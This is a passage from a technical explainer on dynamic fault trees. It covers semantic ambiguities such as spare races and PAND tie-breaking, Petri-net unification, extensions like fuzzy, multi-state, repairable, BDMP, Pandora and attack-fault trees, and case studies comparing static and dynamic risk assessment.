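The choice about conflicts matters when two SPARE gates need the same spare at the same moment. Suppose a common cause disables both primaries through an FDEP, only one spare is available, and the top event is a PAND over the two SPARE gates. If the left gate gets the spare, the right gate fails immediately. The left gate can only fail later, which is the wrong order for the PAND, so the top event never occurs. If the right gate gets the spare, the left gate fails immediately, and the top event occurs when the spare fails.

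If the common cause has a 0.1 chance of occurring, the spare is cold with the same failure rate, and nothing else can fail, the unreliability is 0 in the first case and 0.0052 in the second. Choosing between the two outcomes with equal probability gives 0.0026. Katoen and Stoelinga distinguish such a race from a probabilistic choice because there is no quantitative information about its outcome. A solver that leaves the outcome unspecified therefore reports the range from 0 to 0.0052.

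Which SPARE gate gets the spare matters here only because a PAND gate sits above them. Under an AND gate, the system would fail when the spare fails, whichever gate was using it. Under an OR gate, it would fail immediately. Junges and colleagues note that in many trees the open choices have no effect on reliability.

Tools also differ in how they handle a spare that contains another SPARE gate. Suppose a communication system has a main radio and a backup. Each radio has a power unit with its own adapter, and both power units can use one shared battery. The backup's adapter fails while the main radio is still in use. Under early claiming, which Storm uses, the backup takes the battery immediately, so the main radio cannot use it if its own adapter fails later. Under late claiming, which DFTCalc uses, the backup takes the battery only when it goes into service, so the main radio can still use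 it.

### Repair raises more questions

The rules above concern components that stay failed. If components can be repaired, the analyst also has to say when a gate recovers. In the earlier example, a PAND has the switch S on the left and the primary P on the right. Suppose S fails, a technician repairs it, and then P fails. Rauzy's version of the gate keeps a record of S's failure after the repair, while the version by Monti and colleagues does not. Rauzy sees no general reason to prefer either version.

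For this switch, forgetting is clearly right, because a repaired switch can bring the backup into use. But the rule that Monti and colleagues use causes a different problem, because their PAND recovers only when its last input does. If S fails before P and the technician repairs S first, the gate stays failed until P is repaired, even though the repaired switch might already be able to transfer the work to the backup.

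Spares raise a similar question when components can be repaired, because a spare that has failed or is in use can then become available again. Several SPARE gates may be waiting for it, so the model needs a rule for which one gets it. The model also needs a rule for which failed component a busy repair crew fixes first. Monti and colleagues make both rules explicit parts of the model.

For trees without spares, they prove that any remaining freedom in the order of simultaneous steps does not affect the probabilities. They also extend the model to spares, but do not allow a component with a SPARE gate to depend on an FDEP as well. This restriction rules out the race described above rather than specifying its outcome.

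### Attempts to fix the meaning

The 1992 gates were explained in words and pictures, which left cases like these open. *Formal Semantics for Computational Engineering* (Coppit, Sullivan and Dugan, 2000) gave dynamic trees a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each tree means. The table lists these rules under Galileo. But a formal definition settles the result only if the software follows it. Junges and colleagues report that an algorithm said to match this definition gives different results for some trees in which a gate triggers an FDEP.

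Other researchers wrote their own definitions, often for new solvers. In 2016 Sebastian Junges, Dennis Guck, Joost-Pieter Katoen and Mariëlle Stoelinga compared these definitions in *Uncovering Dynamic Fault Trees*. They sorted them by which gates are allowed, how failures spread, how spares are claimed and activated, and how races for a spare are resolved. *Fault Trees and Reliability Engineering*, a later summary of this line of work, attributes the difficulties to gates that were developed independently, each with rules that describe only its own behaviour.

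Junges and colleagues (2018) express all these rules in one framework, a Petri net. A Petri net is a diagram in which "transitions" add tokens to "places" or remove them. Each basic event has a transition that fires after a random time and puts a token in the place that represents the component's failure. Gate transitions fire as soon as the right tokens are present.

In Katoen's example, B's failure puts a token in the place "B failed", which enables two immediate transitions. One puts a token in "X failed" and the other in "Z fail-safe". If the transition for X has the higher priority, it fires first and Z then fails. If the two have equal priority, either may fire first. The transitions are also divided into groups. A conflict within a group is resolved at random, according to weights, while a conflict between groups is left unresolved.

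With the inclusive gate in this example, a random choice with equal weights gives an unreliability of 0.2055, halfway between the two earlier answers.

Junges and colleagues reproduce the five sets of rules by changing only the priorities and the groups, while the places, the transitions and the connections between them stay the same. An analyst can therefore trace a disagreement between two tools to a particular pair of steps. The nets are also reasonably small because their size grows in proportion to the tree's. One benchmark tree with 103 elements becomes a net with 376 places and 378 transitions.

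The framework can also expose trees that have no sensible meaning. In one example, a priority-OR gate has A as its left input and B as its right, so it fails only if A fails strictly before B. The gate's failure triggers an FDEP that makes B fail. If A fails, the gate and B fail at the same instant. But then A did not fail strictly before B, so the gate should not have failed or triggered the FDEP. Under the 2018 rules, no set of priorities satisfies all of this tree's requirements, and Junges and colleagues reject it as ill-formed.

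They describe their new rules as "presumably more intuitive" than the others. This may be a good reason to make them the default in a tool, but it doesn't make them correct for a particular system. A priority decides the order of steps that take no time in the model but do take time in real equipment, and the tree doesn't show which step is faster.

### What an analyst can do

An analyst should report both the tool and the rules used in the calculation, in particular whether each PAND is inclusive or exclusive, when FDEPs take effect, and how the solver assigns a spare that several gates need at once. Another engineer can then reproduce the result or find out why a different tool gives a different one.

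Removing the ambiguity from the tree is often better. If B alone brings down the system in Katoen's example, the engineer can replace Z with B, which gives 0.3935. If A has to fail before B, a PAND directly over A and B gives 0.0175. Neither result depends on the order in which a solver updates the gates.

If a tie can happen, the engineer has to find out what the equipment does in that case. Suppose a single power supply feeds both the switch S and the primary P. If the switch needs that supply to transfer the work, losing the supply leaves the backup unused, and an inclusive PAND is right. If the switch stores enough energy to complete one transfer, the backup takes over, and an exclusive PAND is right. If the energy store can fail, it needs its own basic event.

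The same applies to a race for a spare. A controller may always serve the left unit first, so there is no race. If tests show that the right unit gets the spare 30% of the time, the analyst can justify a random choice with that weight, and the unreliability in the earlier example becomes 0.3 × 0.0052 ≈ 0.0016.

If nobody knows how the equipment behaves, the analyst can report a range. In an example from Katoen and Stoelinga, a pump system's unreliability lies between 0.00586 and 0.00598, depending on how its conflicts are resolved. The difference is about 2%, too small to affect most decisions. With a range from 0.0175 to 0.3935, the engineer would need to investigate the mechanism before using the result.

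The range a solver reports covers only the choices its own rules leave open. DFTCalc and Storm each return a single number for Katoen's tree, so users can't tell from either result that the other reading exists. An analyst can find such cases by looking for events that reach a PAND by more than one route and calculating the tree under both the inclusive and the exclusive rule.

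## Other extensions and when they are worth using

Dynamic gates drop the static-tree assumption that the order of failures is irrelevant. Other extensions drop other assumptions, for example that the analyst knows every failure probability or that failures only happen by accident.

Ruijters and Stoelinga reviewed more than 150 papers for their 2015 survey. They searched seven databases for "fault tree" and followed references from the papers they found. They excluded papers that were not in English or seemed poor. They also excluded papers that only built fault trees, applied them or used them for diagnosis, unless the paper also contained a new method. The survey is therefore a good guide to what researchers have invented, but not to what engineers use. It compares 25 variants besides the standard dynamic tree, grouped into those that deal with uncertain probabilities, dependent events,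 repair, timing, changing states and miscellaneous additions such as attacks. Ruijters and Stoelinga call this range of variants a "wild jungle" and ask for field studies of which extensions are most useful in practice.

### Probabilities known only roughly

For a new component, an engineer may have only an expert's opinion that its failure probability is "low". A fuzzy fault tree replaces the exact probability with a fuzzy number, which gives each possible probability a grade from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the description. In the survey's example, 0.1 fits "low" with grade 1 and 0.3 fits with grade 0.5, meaning that half of the experts would call 0.3 low.

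*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition and a fast algorithm. Its example is a road trip that fails if both the phone and the car fail, and the car fails if either its engine or its battery does. With probabilities of 0.8 for the phone and 0.1 and 0.4 for the two parts of the car, the trip fails with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.368. Suppose the phone's probability is instead "about 0.8", with a grade that falls linearly from 1 at 0.8 to 0 at 0.7 and 0.9. The values with a grade of at least 0.5 run from 0.75 to 0.85. Solving the tree at these two ends gives the trip's range at the same grade, 0.345 to 0.391. Repeating this at other grades gives the trip's full fuzzy failure probability.

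Any solver for static trees can do these calculations, and ten grades need only twenty runs. Dang and colleagues tested the method with Storm on 125 random trees averaging 239 nodes, and each tree took less than three seconds. Earlier methods often approximated every intermediate result with a simple triangular shape, which generally overestimates the risk by an unknown amount.

The shortcut works because static trees are coherent, so the highest input probabilities always give the highest output. Dang and colleagues leave dynamic trees to future work, and the PAND gate over switch S and primary P shows why they are harder. If P's failure probability could be anything from 0.1 to almost 1, solving only at the two ends would miss the peak in the gate's output probability between them. Fuzzy grades are also not probabilities, so a fuzzy result does not give a regulator a range that contains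 the true risk with 95% confidence.

### Partial failures and dependent components

Multi-state fault trees allow a component to have states between fully working and fully failed. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of two pumps, each of which can be working, slow or stopped. The system fails if either pump stops or both are slow, and once one pump slows down, the other is more likely to fail.

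The dependence can matter as much as the extra state. Suppose that neither pump ever stops, that each has a 0.1 chance of slowing during the mission, and that the first to slow doubles the rate for the other. The probability that both slow is then 0.0193, compared with 0.0100 under independence. The standard dynamic gates have no intermediate state, and a SPARE gate raises a unit's failure rate only when the unit is put to use. The richer model needs more data. For two identical pumps that can also stop, it needs five rates, while an ordinary tree needs one.

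In *Modelling complexity in system safety*, Tolo and Andrews (2025) present Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2), which keeps the static tree and models only the dependent parts separately. The analyst identifies each group of dependent events and builds a small Markov chain or Petri net for it. For the pumps, this gives a probability of 0.810 that neither is slow, 0.171 that exactly one is, and 0.019 that both are. The solver then converts the whole tree into a binary decision diagram and uses these joint probabilities wherever a path through the diagram involves both pumps. It multiplies the probabilities of independent events as usual.

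The 2025 version extends this to dependent subsystems, such as a standby train of equipment that starts only when the main train fails. It first reduces each train to a single event with its own failure and repair times. If two fault trees share components, the solver calculates both trees for each combination of working and failed shared components, and weights the results by that combination's probability.

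With D2T2, analysts can include any dependency they can model, without fitting it to a dynamic gate. Tolo and Andrews explain the method with formulas and report no numerical tests, so they do not show how fast it is on a large plant. Much of the saving would disappear if common causes joined most components into one group, because the "small" model would then cover most of the system.

### Repair, restarts and standby

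Repairable fault trees add repair boxes, which specify what starts a repair and which components it covers. This repair policy can matter more than the repair time. Suppose two redundant units each fail once in 1,000 hours on average and a repair takes ten hours. If a separate crew starts on each unit as soon as it fails, the system is down about 0.01% of the time. If a crew comes only after both have failed and restores them together in ten hours, the system is down about 0.66% of the time, 68 times as much.

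In some versions, the solver chooses the repair policy that minimizes the cost of failures, repairs and downtime. Static methods cannot do these calculations, so state explosion is again a problem. The analyst also has to specify exactly when a gate recovers, as with repairable dynamic trees.

State/event trees go further by giving each component a diagram of its possible states and the events that move it between them, which suits software. In the survey's example, two computer processes each fail about once every ten hours, a watchdog restarts any failed process once an hour, and the system fails when both are down. The mean time to system failure is 15 hours without the watchdog and about 110 hours with restarts at fixed hourly intervals. A Markov chain that treats the restarts as random, with the same average rate, gives only 65 hours. State/event trees can represent the fixed schedule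 because their solvers translate them into Petri nets that allow fixed delays. But *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* notes that efficient ways to analyse them are lacking.

Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMP) model both repair and standby. In *A new formalism that combines advantages of fault-trees and Markov models*, Bouissou and Bon (2003) aimed to describe complex dynamic systems in a form nearly as readable as a fault tree. Each leaf is a small Markov chain, usually with one mode for when the component is required and another for when it is on standby. An arrow called a trigger switches part of the tree between these modes.

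For example, a trigger can run from the electricity grid to a diesel generator. When the grid fails, the generator is required and may fail to start or fail while running. When the grid returns, the generator goes back to standby. The original dynamic gates cannot describe this cycle because they do not model repair. Bouissou works at the French utility EDF, which developed BDMP into commercial software. *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems* (2017) presents EDF's emergency power supply problem, which Storm solved, and models it as a BDMP.

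According to *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (2020), these models are fairly easy to build but can require a lot of resources to solve, especially if the system is repairable and rarely fails. Bäckström, Bouissou and colleagues report in *Introduction and Demonstration of the I&AB Quantification Method* that safety assessments of nuclear plants still use static models, and that full-size plant models are too large for a fully dynamic analysis of non-trivial accidents.

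### Sequences without failure rates

All the methods above need numbers to calculate a probability. *Pandora* (Walker, 2009) instead uses logic alone to find the sequences of failures that make a system fail. Besides the PAND and priority-OR gates, it has a SAND gate, which requires its inputs to fail simultaneously.

Logical rules then simplify the tree, much as Boolean algebra simplifies a static one. "A before B", "B before A" and "A and B at the same time" cover every possible order, so if all three cause system failure, they reduce to "A and B". The analyst can delete any sequence that requires both "A before B" and "B before A", because it is impossible. The earlier system of a primary P, a backup B and a switch S reduces to "S before P, or both P and B", although this does not show which of the two is more likely.

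The number of possible orders, counting ties, grows quickly, from 13 for three events to 541 for five. Dynamic fault trees also have cut sequences, so Pandora's main additions are its explicit treatment of ties and its simplification rules. Pandora has no counterpart to the dormancy factor, which is meaningful only with failure rates.

### Deliberate attacks

An attack tree has the same structure as a fault tree, but its leaves are an attacker's actions. Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga show in *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* that the static versions are mathematically equivalent until the analyst adds numbers. A fault tree combines the probabilities of all routes to failure because an accident can happen by any of them, while an attack tree usually takes the maximum because an attacker may try only the most promising route. In one of their examples, the same tree gives a probability of 0.455 for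 an accidental failure and 0.35 for an attack.

Attack trees also treat time differently from fault trees. Two components wear out in parallel, but one burglar who has to disable an alarm and silence a dog needs the sum of the two times. Attack trees model this with a sequential-AND gate, confusingly also abbreviated to SAND.

Attack-fault trees combine component failures and deliberate attacks. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* describes SAFT-GT, a toolchain that builds them largely automatically. In one example, a drone may hit a person because a rotor breaks or because an attacker floods its network and control messages get lost. SAFT-GT searched about 272,400 published software vulnerabilities, found 77 that affected relevant parts of the drone system, and added the matching attacks to hand-drawn fault trees. The largest combined tree had 1,845 nodes. A full run took about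 15 minutes, mostly to search the database and list software dependencies. Converting each tree to a dynamic fault tree and solving it in Storm took less than four seconds.

Speed was therefore less of a problem than finding the probabilities of basic attacks, which Budde and colleagues say are very hard to know. SAFT-GT derives them from a public score that estimates how likely hackers are to exploit each vulnerability, and its developers recommend using the results only to compare configurations of the same system. At a workshop with seven researchers, six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant, but only one rated it applicable and the other six were neutral. One participant was sceptical about relying on calculated figures when many successful attacks are never recorded.

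### When the detail changes a decision

*Comparative analysis of static and dynamic probabilistic risk assessment* (Mattenberger, Mathias and Go, 2015) uses three methods to assess the same thruster pod for a crewed spacecraft. The pod has two groups of three thrusters. In each group, one thruster fires until it fails, then the second takes over, then the third. Losing two thrusters in a group forces the crew to abort, which counts as a loss of mission, and losing all three counts as a loss of crew. The spacecraft takes 24 hours to reach the International Space Station, stays for 210 days and returns within four hours. Each group must fire 3,000 times.

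The static tree divided the firings equally among the three thrusters and did not account for an abort shortening the mission. The hybrid, a spreadsheet tool based on fault trees, included the takeovers and the shorter mission but left out combinations of different failures, such as one thruster failing to open and another failing to close. The simulation included all these effects and took 11 hours to run 100,000 missions.

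Mattenberger and colleagues then repeated the comparison with common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several thrusters, about ten times less likely. The table shows each method's estimate as a percentage of the simulation's:

| Method and inputs | Loss of mission | Loss of crew |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, original inputs | 67% | 74% |
| Static tree, original inputs | 65% | 40% |
| Hybrid, fewer common-cause failures | 25% | 89% |
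| Static tree, fewer common-cause failures | 88% | 67% |

The simulation is also a model, and its figures for loss of crew are uncertain. A rough calculation from the published failure rates suggests about twenty such losses in 100,000 runs, so the standard error is about a fifth of the estimate. Chance could account for part of the hybrid's 26% shortfall, but the static tree's 60% shortfall is too large to explain that way.

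The extra detail made little difference to deciding what to fix first. Valves failing to open or close were the main risk in both the hybrid and the simulation, and the static tree showed that common causes accounted for most of that risk. An engineer would have protected the valves against common causes either way. Once that problem was reduced, however, the hybrid left out three quarters of the risk to the mission, because combinations of different failures now mattered most.

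Mattenberger and colleagues recommend using the hybrid for early designs and moving to simulation as the design matures. They think a static tree is suitable again for checking the finished design, when cautious assumptions are acceptable. That check needs care, because in their own study the assumption that firings divide equally was optimistic. An underestimate of 60% would make a risk of 1 in 4,000 look like 1 in 10,000, enough to pass a design that should fail.

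In the vehicle-guidance study with BMW, dynamic detail could change the choice of design. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* compares eight arrangements of self-driving functions on a car's computers, using trees of up to 305 elements. Two of the arrangements had almost the same probability of failing within 10,000 hours, about 1.0%, but they differed in the probability of losing full functionality in that time. It was 5.2% for the arrangement with a normal control path and a safety path that was always running, and 1.6% for the one with a main path and an unpowered fallback. A manufacturer that cares how often customers have to drive with reduced functions would prefer the second. Static trees cannot provide most of the study's measures of such degraded operation.

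The failure rates in this study were illustrative and not BMW's, so it does not show which arrangement is better in a real car.

### Models that need data nobody has

All these extensions need numbers that analysts often lack, and a detailed model with guessed inputs can look more reliable than a simple one without being so. A company may know how often a pump fails, but not how much more often it fails when its neighbour is slow. Even the NASA comparison used component failure rates from a data book whose reference is a 1984 standard for nuclear power stations.

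However, precise rates are not always necessary. Pandora finds failure sequences without using any rates, and *Systematic extraction of Minimal Cut Sequences from a BDMP model* does the same for BDMP. These sequences can reveal a dangerous order of events that a designer overlooked.

If the missing number has a plausible range, the analyst can solve the model at several values within it. In the pump example, if the first pump to slow leaves the other's rate unchanged, the probability that both slow is 0.010. If it triples the rate, the probability is 0.028. If the design can tolerate a probability of 0.03, it passes in both cases, and the analyst doesn't need to measure the effect. If it can tolerate only 0.02, the decision depends on the effect, and testing the pumps may be worth the cost.

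Sensitivity tests can also show where better data or equipment would make little difference. In the BMW study, improving fault detection hardly changed the failure probability of the design with the unpowered fallback. Solvers can make such tests faster by calculating bounds instead of exact answers. For the largest tree in that study, Storm needed about 35 minutes to calculate the exact failure probability, but only 12 seconds to find it to within 1%. These bounds account only for the error from leaving some states unexplored, not for errors in the failure rates.

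None of these checks can make up for a dependency that is missing from the model. In the thruster study, an analyst could have varied every failure rate in the hybrid without discovering the risk from combinations of different failures.
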